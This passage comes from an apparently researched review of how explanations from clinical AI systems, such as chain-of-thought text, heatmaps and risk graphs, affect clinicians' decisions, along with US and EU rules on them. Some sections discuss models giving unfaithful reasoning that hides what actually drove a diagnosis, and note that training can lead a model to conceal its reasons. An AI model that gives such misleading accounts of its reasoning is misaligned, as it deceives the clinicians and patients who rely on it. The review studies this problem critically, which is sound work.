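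The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. A control group of 24 had no AI help. The others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists), a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short reason for each (30), or a single diagnosis with a chain of thought (23). The researchers did not correct GPT-4's errors.

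| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a right diagnosis: right explanation, wrong explanation | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 90.1%, 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Differential list | 65% (first choice), 80% (any of five) | 2.5 points | 87.7%, 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 points | 90.8%, 94.0% | 30.4% |

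Chain of thought was the only format with a statistically significant gain over the control group. It also beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points and the list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists follow good advice and reject bad advice.

The results support the gain in accuracy better than they support this explanation of it. Radiologists who saw the chain of thought followed wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw the list. But those who saw only a diagnosis followed wrong advice just as rarely, so the reasoning did not make radiologists any better at rejecting it. The list may instead have made them more likely to accept it. The group suggests that five named options can make a radiologist feel that nothing has been left out.

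This comparison is also based on few wrong diagnoses. GPT-4 made only four with chain of thought, so the 30.4% comes from 92 decisions about four patients. With the list, its first choice was wrong for seven patients, at least three of whom it had diagnosed correctly with chain of thought.

Radiologists followed the model's correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was wrong and 90.8% of the time when it was right. If they had been checking the reasoning, errors in it should have made them more cautious. They may have recognised the disease from the images and ignored the text, or read the text without noticing the errors.

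Some of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis in 20 right with chain of thought than in the bare format, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. Chain of thought still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with chain of thought, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis. The group argues that this comparison leaves out the cases where AI help mattered most.

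The experiment also did not test whether GPT-4's reasoning was faithful. A persuasive but unfaithful chain of thought might have helped the radiologists just as much.

### Reasoning as a sign of authority

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that chain of thought encourages people to defer to AI. Their paper is purely conceptual, so it has no data to compare with Spitzer's.

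The argument is that phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system look like something that thinks. This alone doesn't make people defer to it, but they are likely to if they also believe it knows more than they do, a belief encouraged by years of headlines about AI beating doctors. They may then adopt the system's judgement instead of weighing it against their own. Lack and colleagues cite an earlier study in which some participants saw an explanation that contradicted medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

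They recommend actively discouraging people from asking models for reasons, although they do not claim that chain of thought always increases deference. They cite dermatology experiments in which experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did.

Spitzer's data provide a limited test of whether written reasoning increases deference. If it did, radiologists should have followed wrong diagnoses more often when they were given the reasoning, and they did not. But these radiologists were experienced specialists, and GPT-4 made few errors. They were also willing to follow correct diagnoses when the reasoning was wrong, which would fit the theory that written reasoning increases deference.

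Another experiment, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), found that reasoning traces, summaries of them and later justifications all led to high trust in wrong answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about dermatology questions without knowing that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. Their accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when they should not have. These results support warning clinicians about written reasoning more than withholding it.

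### An argument the clinician can check

If the model in the opening example diagnosed the blood clot by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, and its argument about surgery, the calf and the pulse played no part, then the argument is unfaithful. The physician can still check the argument by reading the surgical notes, looking at the calf and taking the pulse, and can order a scan to check the diagnosis.

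Barez and colleagues discuss a case like this as an objection to their own view, and grant that a textbook explanation can help a doctor verify a diagnosis even if the model didn't use it. Philosophers of science have long distinguished how someone arrives at an idea from what justifies it. A proof is valid even if its author first guessed the result. If the patient has these three signs, they are evidence of a clot whatever happened inside the model. The signs and medical knowledge justify the physician's belief in the diagnosis without any need to trust the model.

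People also rationalise, and medicine does not require a consultant's stated reasons to match what happened in their brain. Barez and colleagues reply that we can cross-examine people using other evidence, that training can lead a model to hide what drives its answers, and that researchers may legitimately inspect a model's internals but not a person's mind. Their first point is weaker here, because a physician who checks each fact in the model's reasoning against the patient is cross-examining the model.

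A stronger objection is that a fluent writer can find support for almost any diagnosis. GPT-3.5 only had to explain why the complaints fitted, so its explanations could leave out what did not fit. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and writes a convincing argument for 95% of its right diagnoses and 80% of its wrong ones. A convincing argument then raises the probability that the diagnosis is right only from 80% to 83%. If checking the facts exposes half of the convincing arguments for wrong diagnoses and none of those for right ones, an argument that passes the check raises the probability to 90%, so the physician gains more from checking the argument than from reading it.

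Some claims are also hard to check. A physician can check a stated pulse rate by counting, but may be unable to judge whether a lesion's texture is typical of cancer. Even if every stated fact is true, the argument may leave out a finding that points to another disease.

Unfaithful reasoning can matter for the patient as well as for engineers looking for faults. Suppose the record contains "known pulmonary embolism", which staff copied from an old note that was wrong. The model takes the diagnosis from that line, but its response mentions only the surgery, the calf and the pulse. All three facts are true, so the physician finds no error when checking the argument. A faithful report would have mentioned the old note, and the physician could have found that nobody had confirmed the clot.

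A checkable argument from a language model can be a good reason to investigate or treat, if the physician checks it and looks for what it leaves out. Checked this way, it explains the diagnosis but not the model's decision, so it can't show whether the model's agreement with the diagnosis is independent evidence or just repeats something already in the record.

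## Where an explanation enters the diagnostic procedure

A physician needs time to check a model's argument against the patient. Diagnosis usually takes several steps, and an explanation that helps at one step can distract at another.

### From a first impression to a diagnosis

*Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine* (Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues, 2024) uses the case of a 32-year-old woman who comes to an emergency department with a high fever, a dry cough and several days of dark urine. She has a respiratory infection and autoimmune haemolytic anaemia, in which the immune system destroys red blood cells.

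Experienced clinicians often start by recognising a pattern. A telling symptom brings a familiar disease to mind, sometimes within seconds. At this step an explanation helps only if it points to something the clinician has overlooked. Each explanation takes little attention, but the demand adds up on a ward with many alerts. Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten intensive care and emergency clinicians in Toronto, many of whom worried that prediction tools would worsen alarm fatigue. They suggested showing a result only when the model was very certain of it.

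The physician then tests each candidate disease against the findings. Acute leukaemia could also explain the woman's dark urine, fever and cough, but not the absence of blasts (immature blood cells) in her blood or the presence of an antibody that reacts with red cells in general. The anaemia explains both findings. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation, because the physician accepts the diagnosis that best explains the findings.

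An AI system could help here by listing the findings for and against each disease, although the physician would have to check them. Ploug and Holm (2025) point out in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that most current systems instead go from the data to a label without explicitly comparing the alternatives. A chart of feature scores for "anaemia" could rank dark urine first and still give no reason to reject leukaemia.

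If two diagnoses remain, the physician orders a test to distinguish them. The most useful explanation at this point would show which missing result could change the model's output. For example, Tonekaboni's interviewees wanted to know when a model lacked part of a patient's history. A poor suggestion does more harm here than at the earlier steps, because it may lead to an unnecessary test.

Clinicians discussing a case with colleagues need something that everyone can examine. Some of the Toronto clinicians were interested in seeing similar past patients and their outcomes. They thought this could help with diagnosis, but they had no time for it in intensive or emergency care. They also warned that a superficially similar case may mislead, because two patients can reach the same outcome by very different routes.

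The last step is to justify the diagnosis to the patient, who may want to know things that none of the earlier explanations covered.

At every step, clinicians use what they already know to interpret an explanation. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, showed 16 HIV care staff a mock-up with LIME explanations for three patients. The staff used familiar clinical indicators to interpret the predictions, but said patients' social circumstances were central to their own assessment of risk. They also wanted predictions to lead to something they could do for the patient. The risk levels were fixed illustrations, not real predictions for these patients, so the study can't show whether the explanations would have helped staff notice an error.

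### Nine infants and a risk graph

Clinicians who look for cerebral palsy, a movement disorder that begins in early childhood, find much of their reasoning hard to put into words. One described it as "this gut feeling, this suspicion, from observing the child". Specialists can usually diagnose it confidently only when a child is one to two years old, although treatment works better if it starts before six months.

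Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it built software around a model that estimates an infant's risk from a three-minute video. The team had tried several XAI methods, but none produced explanations that satisfied clinicians. Asking the clinicians what they wanted did not work either, because they found it hard to imagine using such a system. So the developers showed three clinicians the prediction alone and waited for questions. To limit the effect on the infants' care, they showed it only after the clinicians had decided what to do next.

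For the first infant, the model gave a risk of 1%, which matched the clinicians' view. They shrugged, said it was good to agree with the machine, and did not ask for a reason.

The second infant also got 1%, but a specialist called Hanne had noticed some slightly worrying signs and planned another examination in three months. She asked whether she could see what in the video had led to the model's result, to find out whether she and the model were "thinking alike".

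The developers got the idea for their explanation from watching clinicians disagree about a video of an infant. One clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy and two did not. She replayed a ten-second stretch, pointing at the screen, and after the third replay the other two said they saw the signs too. None of them had described the signs in words. The developers then added a graph of the model's risk estimate for each five-second window, so that clinicians could replay the parts with the highest estimates.

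The clinicians were confident that the third infant showed no signs of cerebral palsy. The model gave an overall risk of 8%, and the graph rose in the last 30 seconds. Hanne and a colleague replayed that part, a sixth of the video, and noticed a clenched fist. A clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy, but on its own it usually means little. Hanne said she could now check her own observations against the model's.

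The first serious disagreement was over the eighth infant. The model gave a risk of 76%, while the clinicians thought the risk was low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and did a further assessment of the infant's movements, which gave a poor score. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to watch the child more closely.

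Sporsem and colleagues conclude that the clinicians trusted the system because they could compare its predictions with their own judgement. The graph shows the model's own output for short stretches of video, so it needs no separate explanation method. However, like a heatmap, it shows where the risk rose but not why. Hanne and her colleague inferred that the clenched fist was the reason, but the model may have responded to something else in those 30 seconds. Sporsem and colleagues warn that such a graph can create an illusion of understanding, in which clinicians assume that the model reasons as they do. When they disagree with the model, they may assume that they missed something instead of questioning the model. Hanne's reaction to the eighth infant is consistent with this concern.

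The study followed three clinicians and measured neither their accuracy nor the model's. It does not report the infants' later diagnoses, so the second look at the eighth infant may have caught a real problem or only prolonged a family's worry. Two authors were also informants, and one of them may benefit financially if the system goes on sale.

If clinicians look for reasons only when they disagree with a model, they will not notice when it reaches the answer they expected through a shortcut. Giving explanations only on request saves time, but someone else then has to check a sample of the cases where clinician and model agreed.

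### Recommendations, evidence and the order of opinions

Most explainable systems name one answer and give reasons for it. Tim Miller, whose ideas Sporsem and colleagues use to interpret their study, calls this "recommend and defend". The approach is quick and suits decisions that are simple or must be made in very large numbers. But the clinician can only react to the system's answer, so a physician who suspects leukaemia gets little help from a list of reasons for anaemia.

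In evaluative AI, Miller's alternative, the clinician chooses which hypotheses to explore, and the system supplies evidence for and against each without recommending one. In Miller's example, a skin cancer tool removes the unlikely conditions and shows the evidence for and against several plausible ones, such as melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. Weighing this evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and people may prefer the recommendation. Miller therefore proposes evaluative AI for important decisions that are fairly rare and leave time to think.

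Sporsem and colleagues count the risk graph as evaluative because clinicians used it to test their own judgement. Their study only partly tests Miller's design, since the system still gave one overall score and considered only one disease. In the experiment described earlier, GPT-4 gave radiologists a list of five diagnoses, which is closer in form to Miller's design but helped them less than a single diagnosis with a chain of thought. However, GPT-4 chose the five diagnoses and gave only reasons in favour of each. Neither study tested the effect of giving clinicians evidence against a hypothesis they had chosen.

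Designers also have to decide whether the clinician or the system gives an opinion first. The argument for letting the clinician go first is that agreement is then stronger evidence that the diagnosis is right. Suppose a diagnosis is a yes-or-no question with even odds, the clinician and the system are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right about 94% of the time. If the clinician sees the system's answer first and always adopts it, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time.

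With this order, the system saves no time because the clinician must first make a full assessment without help. An opinion given after the decision may also come too late to change it, although Hanne's group did reconsider the eighth infant. The team used this order for every infant, so we can't tell from the study whether it worked better than the reverse.

Some systems have to give their output before the clinician has formed an opinion. Tonekaboni and colleagues asked intensive care clinicians in Toronto to imagine an alarm predicting cardiac arrest within minutes in a patient nobody had been worried about. Waiting for the clinician's opinion would defeat the alarm's purpose. A short list of the factors behind the alarm can at least show clinicians where to look, and those in the study valued feature scores for this reason.

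Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 Dutch clinicians about a simple made-up example and found that feature scores can be so simple that clinicians find them hard to believe. Both groups of clinicians were reacting to imagined tools, so their preferences might change with real patients.

### Checking a model against critical symptoms

Developers can make some comparisons with clinical reasoning before a model is used on the ward, without taking any of the clinician's time at the bedside. They can use the abductive explanations described earlier to check whether the features that guarantee a model's output include the critical symptom that clinicians rely on.

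Sonna and Grastien tried this with three simple types of model on public datasets. They had no clinicians to name the critical symptoms, so they searched the data for combinations of features that occurred only in patients with a positive label. In the heart disease data, they found one that covered 37 patients. The models classified all 37 correctly, but the best model's reasoning was misaligned by this test in fewer than 6% of these cases, and the neural network's in about 14%. In the breast tumour data, a combination covered 180 cases. The models again made no errors, but even the best model's reasoning was aligned in only about 14% of cases.

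The breast tumour result is doubtful because the rule seems backwards. It classifies a tumour with a smooth outline and even texture as certainly cancerous, although an irregular outline is the usual warning sign. The labels for benign and malignant tumours were probably reversed. The heart disease rule may have the same fault, since it includes a reassuring test result. Sonna and Grastien say that rules derived from data need careful validation, and a clinician would probably have questioned the tumour rule at once.

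They also propose a less strict test. A model passes if it makes the right diagnosis and at least one of its abductive explanations contains the critical symptom. The invented sepsis model with its alarm set at 15% failed the strict test because it had two good reasons, but it passes this one.

However, a model would also pass if its second sufficient reason were a ward marker. Developers could use the strict test to find every reason that is sufficient without the critical symptom, then ask clinicians which of those reasons make medical sense.

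### Justification before understanding

Bodlović and colleagues argue that a doctor who questions an AI system usually wants justification more than understanding. In their imagined conversation about the woman with dark urine, the doctor first asks why she has these symptoms, and the system answers that she has anaemia. The doctor then asks, "What about acute leukaemia?" From this point the doctor wants reasons to accept one diagnosis over another.

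Bodlović and colleagues follow the philosopher Alison Hills in treating understanding as an ability to reason correctly about similar cases. The doctor doesn't need to know what the system would have concluded if the woman had once been addicted to drugs. Some hypothetical questions do matter, because the doctor rules out leukaemia by asking what the disease would have done to her blood. They accept that such questions matter, but regard understanding as a means to the right diagnosis.

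They also describe a case in which justification seems less important. Suppose the system correctly diagnoses this woman on good medical grounds but would be wrong for every other set of symptoms. It succeeds by luck, yet the doctor may not care, because the diagnosis is right and passes every check. They conclude that the aim is an accurate diagnosis, and that justification and understanding are valuable when they contribute to it.

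A doctor can't tell from a single answer whether the system was right by luck. The blood results justify the diagnosis even without the system, but the same doctor may use the system for another patient the next day. To rely on it appropriately then, the doctor needs some understanding of when it fails, even if that understanding adds nothing to the first diagnosis.

Interviews with clinicians partly support the argument. Clinicians in Toronto saw explainability as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. Staff who used Sepsis Watch, the sepsis model that two nurses monitored, cared more about its inputs, validation and intended use than about causes. That information justifies relying on the system, and staff can learn it before a shift instead of during an emergency. It also gives them some idea of when the system might fail, so justification and understanding are less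 distinct in practice.

An explanation that helps a physician defend a decision may not have helped the physician make it. The explanation also doesn't settle who is responsible for the decision. Some of the Dutch clinicians were uneasy about taking responsibility for decisions that involved AI, even if they trusted the system.

### What patients ask

Patients may have different questions from their doctors. Ploug and Holm suggest some that a patient might reasonably ask after a diagnosis that involved AI:

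- What did the AI advise, and why did you follow it or not follow it?
- What alternatives did you consider?
- Where does the AI get its information about me?
- Is it racially biased?
- Who developed it, and do they have a conflict of interest?
- My neighbour has the same symptoms and a different diagnosis, so why is mine not the same?

A heatmap answers none of these questions. Feature scores might help with the question about information, but only if the patient's doctor can translate them. Ploug and Holm warn that the patient then gets an explanation simplified twice, first by the software and then by the doctor.

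They trace such questions to three kinds of puzzlement. Some patients want to know how certain the diagnosis is before they make a serious decision. Others expected a different result and need to know why the evidence doesn't support the one they expected. A third group suspects an error in the process or the result. Two patients can therefore ask "Why do you think I have this?" and need different answers.

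LIME and SHAP explain individual outputs, although Ploug and Holm describe most current methods, including LIME, as explaining only how a system behaves in general. This overstatement doesn't affect their wider point, because neither method describes how the doctor used the advice or who paid for the system. Answers about development and oversight, sometimes called institutional explanations, have to come from the hospital or the developer.

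A patient who doubts the diagnosis may also want to challenge it. Suppose the doctor says the model relies on a certain test result, but the patient has never had that test. The explanation has revealed a possible error, which someone needs to investigate. Ploug and Holm argue that such a patient needs an effective way to contest the result, which may include a right to a second opinion.

Their argument is conceptual, and they did not survey patients. They expect that many patients, perhaps most, will trust their doctor and ask for no explanation. This makes it more practical for doctors to find out what puzzles a particular patient than to give everyone a standard account of the model.

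### Legal tests in December 2026

US law excludes decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth is that a health professional must be able to "independently review the basis" of the software's recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance reissued on 29 January, gives the current interpretation.

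The FDA recommends that developers state the software's intended use and its inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated it. This is almost exactly what staff wanted to know about Sepsis Watch. The software should also give relevant information about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. The agency also says it helps to show how the logic applied to the patient, for example by matching the patient's data to a clinical guideline. The FDA doesn't ask for a heatmap or feature scores, and developers may use other approaches.

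Even so, a good explanation often can't keep software out of device regulation. The FDA holds that software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A sepsis alarm for emergency use would therefore be a device even if it came with all the information staff had asked for.

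At a town hall in March, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials explained how the agency would treat particular kinds of software:

| What the software does | US position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists several treatment options based on a patient's record and clinical guidelines | Not a device, if a professional can review the basis | Can meet all four criteria |
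| Estimates future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | Gives one specific output, but only one is clinically appropriate |
| Estimates the same risk for the next 24 hours | Device | Too urgent for independent review |
| Makes a definitive diagnosis from a medical image | Device | Analyses an image, which fails the first criterion |

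The image classifiers in this report and the cerebral palsy system would all be medical devices in the US, however good their explanations were. Developers could still sell them, but would have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices.

European law puts more emphasis on what people can understand. Ploug and Holm cite the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. They think this requirement, read generously, could include an explanation of the individual case. But it mainly concerns decisions without meaningful human involvement, so it may not cover a diagnosis a physician makes with AI advice.

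The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It does not specify a method, so a developer could argue that a risk graph and clear instructions are enough. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in some decisions that significantly affect them. This right covers a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage but not diagnostic devices in general.

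The main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment to the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Parliament, the amendment delays these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety laws. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists medical devices in the second group, which previously had a deadline of 2 August 2027.

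The duties may also become narrower for medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the amendment allows the EU to limit some of the Act's requirements where they overlap with product-specific law. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system in December 2026 therefore can't yet rely on Article 13 to get an output its staff can interpret, and would have to ask for one in the contract.

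## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

Clinicians can understand an AI system's output without making better decisions. To find out whether an explanation helps, researchers give clinicians cases with known answers and compare their decisions with and without the explanation. If clinicians are 70% accurate alone and 80% accurate with a prediction and a heatmap, the prediction may account for the whole gain. A fair test of the heatmap compares clinicians who see both with clinicians who see only the prediction.

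### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separate trust from reliance. A clinician can distrust a model and still adopt its answer. Researchers measure trust, which is an attitude, with questionnaires, and reliance, which is behaviour, by how far clinicians change their answers after seeing the model's.

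For numerical estimates, a common measure of reliance is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *m*)

Here *p*₁ is the clinician's first estimate, *p*₂ is the estimate after seeing the model's, and *m* is the model's estimate. Suppose a sonographer estimates from an ultrasound image that a pregnancy is at 24 weeks. The model's estimate is 28 weeks, and the sonographer revises the estimate to 27. The weight of advice is (24 − 27)/(24 − 28) = 0.75, so the sonographer moved three-quarters of the way to the model's estimate. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means that the clinician adopted the model's estimate.

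If the true age is 27 weeks, the model was closer than the sonographer's first estimate, and relying on it was appropriate. If it is 25 weeks, the first estimate was closer, and changing it was over-reliance. Sticking to a first estimate when the model is closer is under-reliance.

These definitions don't require a cutoff for how small an error must be for an estimate to count as correct, but they ignore how far the clinician moves. If the true age is 25 weeks, a sonographer who moves only from 24 to 25 ends up exactly right, yet this still counts as over-reliance. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that they are judging whether the behaviour was justified, not whether the estimate improved.

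Measuring accuracy alone can hide over-reliance. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question and is right for 90% of patients. Without explanations, clinicians follow 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones, which makes them 77% accurate. With explanations, they follow 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 83%, but they catch only a fifth of the model's errors instead of half. At a hospital where the model is right for only 60% of patients, the same change in behaviour would lower their accuracy from 68% to 62%.

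Some experiments can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes a pilot that used only cases where the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will improve their accuracy.

### Ten clinicians and 65 ultrasound images

Sonographers normally estimate a fetus's age by measuring it and comparing the result with a growth chart. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine UK sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to judge age by eye from images of the head, a task in which nobody is an expert. Each participant assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart, first without AI, then with a model's estimate, and finally with the estimate and an explanation. The model was a prototype network, so the explanation showed parts of the image next to similar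 parts of training images.

| | No AI | Estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The model's estimates reduced the clinicians' error by about a third. After the explanations were added, the only statistically significant change was a small rise in confidence. The explanations may not have caused this rise, because the clinicians were by then doing the task for the third time.

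The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by always adopting its estimate. Even with explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance, although much of the worry about medical AI is that clinicians will follow it too readily.

The effect also varied widely around these averages. With explanations, six clinicians' errors fell by up to 7.1 days, and four clinicians' errors rose by up to 4.6 days. One clinician whose error fell by 7.1 days had agreed with the model 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them. Another clinician's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. This clinician wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", and stopped looking at its estimates.

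In these two cases, the explanations seem to have changed how often the clinician followed a more accurate model, but they may not have helped the clinician judge which estimates to follow. This can't be true of everyone, since another clinician also gained 7.1 days while rarely agreeing with the model at either stage.

Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations helped were more likely to have improved (*r* = −0.74 between helpfulness and the change in error). But nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't use these results to decide which staff should see explanations.

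Some clinicians found the explanations confusing. One complained that the highlighted boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, while the test image was in a different position. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that explanations based on visual similarity don't suit people who usually work with measurements and anatomical landmarks. Participants' average comfort with the idea of using such algorithms in their own practice also fell over the course of the study, from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5.

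The study was too small to settle whether explanations helped on average. The ten individual changes averaged a 1.4-day improvement, with a 95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7 days. If the true effect were 1.4 days, a similar study would need about 80 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Everyone also saw the explanations last, so practice or boredom could have affected the result.

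### What 35 neurosurgeons did with a heatmap

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, ran a larger study with 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most of them still in training. The participants looked at brain scans from 25 patients with glioma and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade. For each scan they gave their own answer, saw the model's prediction and answered again, then saw a heatmap and gave a final answer. The researchers chose SmoothGrad from 16 heatmap methods because it reflected the model's decisions most faithfully in their tests.

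The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the heatmap. Only the first increase was statistically significant. The model alone was 88.0% accurate on the same scans, and the neurosurgeons with AI did not significantly outperform it.

The paper's counts of individual decisions show what happened when the model was right and when it was wrong:

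| | Correct without AI | Correct with the prediction | Correct with the heatmap too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (670 decisions) | 576 (86%) | 612 (91%) | 616 (92%) |
| Model wrong (89 decisions) | 50 (56%) | 42 (47%) | 43 (48%) |

The prediction improved the neurosurgeons' decisions when it was right and worsened them when it was wrong. An explanation that supported appropriate reliance would have led them to reject the wrong predictions, but the heatmap made little difference. After seeing it, neurosurgeons switched from accepting a wrong prediction to rejecting it in three cases, and from rejecting to accepting in two. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the heatmaps' lack of explicit reasons or descriptions of clinical features that could help a doctor recognise a mistake.

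The heatmap had few chances to help, because the model was wrong about only three of the 25 scans. The neurosurgeons had also answered twice before they saw the heatmap, and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. Showing the prediction and heatmap together might have had a different effect.

Two-thirds of the neurosurgeons asked for an explanation on fewer than 30% of the scans, and five never asked. They were more likely to ask when they disagreed with the model, as the clinicians in the Norwegian cerebral palsy study were. Their trust rose from 5.3 to 6.7 out of 10 when they saw the model's test results, and was 6.6 after they had used the model and its heatmaps on all the scans.

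### Faulty explanations of a good dose

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an explanation is nonsense. Eight clinicians first chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Compared with doses agreed by three specialists, their choices were off by an average of 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the model's recommended dose, and 0.89 with both the recommendation and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. The clinicians' confidence rose from 7.2 out of 10 without AI to 7.8 with the recommendation and 8.5 with the explanation as well.

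In ten cases, the researchers then replaced the explanation with a faulty one. They shuffled the patient's features and their scores, and asked experts to check that none of the results could pass as a rare but plausible clinical situation. The clinicians didn't know about the change. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior clinicians.

This suggests that the clinicians paid attention to the content of the explanations. The radiologists who used GPT-4's written reasoning, by contrast, followed its correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was wrong. But He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combined accuracy and confidence, so a clinician who noticed that an explanation was nonsense and became less sure could have scored lower without choosing a worse dose.

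The normal explanations have a different problem, which is that He's team had constrained them to agree with medical knowledge. For one patient, staff had cut the insulin dose before lunch from 6 units to 3, and blood glucose after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation method indicated that this combination lowered the model's recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. The constrained method indicated that it raised the dose, although the dosing model had not changed. If the original explanation was faithful, the constraint hid a fault in the model. The constraint made the explanations more plausible, and specialists rated more of them as correct, but none of the tests showed that they were more faithful.

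### Heatmaps and a deliberately biased model

Clinicians most need protection when the model is unsound. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect them, in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

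Each participant assessed two patients without AI, three with a standard model and three with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that rated pneumonia as highly likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density.

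| Model | Change from 73.0% accuracy without AI: prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, participants who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who did not, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps might therefore have reversed more than half of the accuracy loss the model caused, or made it slightly worse. Even with an effect at the top of that range, participants would have been more accurate without the model.

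The heatmap in Malcom and Smith's example seems to have been faithful, since it highlighted elderly patients' bones rather than their lungs. To benefit from it, a clinician had to notice this, recognise it as a sign of a bad model and disregard the prediction. The participants in the dog-breed experiment had the same difficulty. Jabbour's team finished collecting data in January 2023 and used written cases instead of real patients, so the effect may be larger or smaller with today's systems or in hospitals.

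### Why two reviews reach different totals

Two reviews give quite different impressions of this research. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found more studies with no improvement than with an improvement. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, classed two-thirds of the results on clinicians' decisions as positive.

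| | Jackson and colleagues | Ud Din and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Studies included | 45, on any medical task | 51, on imaging only |
| Clinicians per study | At least 30 | 1 to 118, with a median of 10 |
| Studies of how explanations affected performance | 13 | 34 |
| Better | 5 | 23 |
| No effect | 6 | 4 |
| Worse | 2 | 1 |
| Mixed | – | 6 |

Much of the difference between the reviews comes from the comparisons they used. Jackson and colleagues treat explanation as a separate factor, and describe the two harmful results as worse than those with AI that gave no explanation. Ud Din and colleagues also accept comparisons with no AI. They count the neurosurgeon study as positive because accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 88.5% with an explained prediction. But accuracy was already 87.7% with the prediction alone, and adding the explanation had no significant effect. The ultrasound study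 would also change category, because it found a large improvement over no AI but no significant improvement over the estimate alone.

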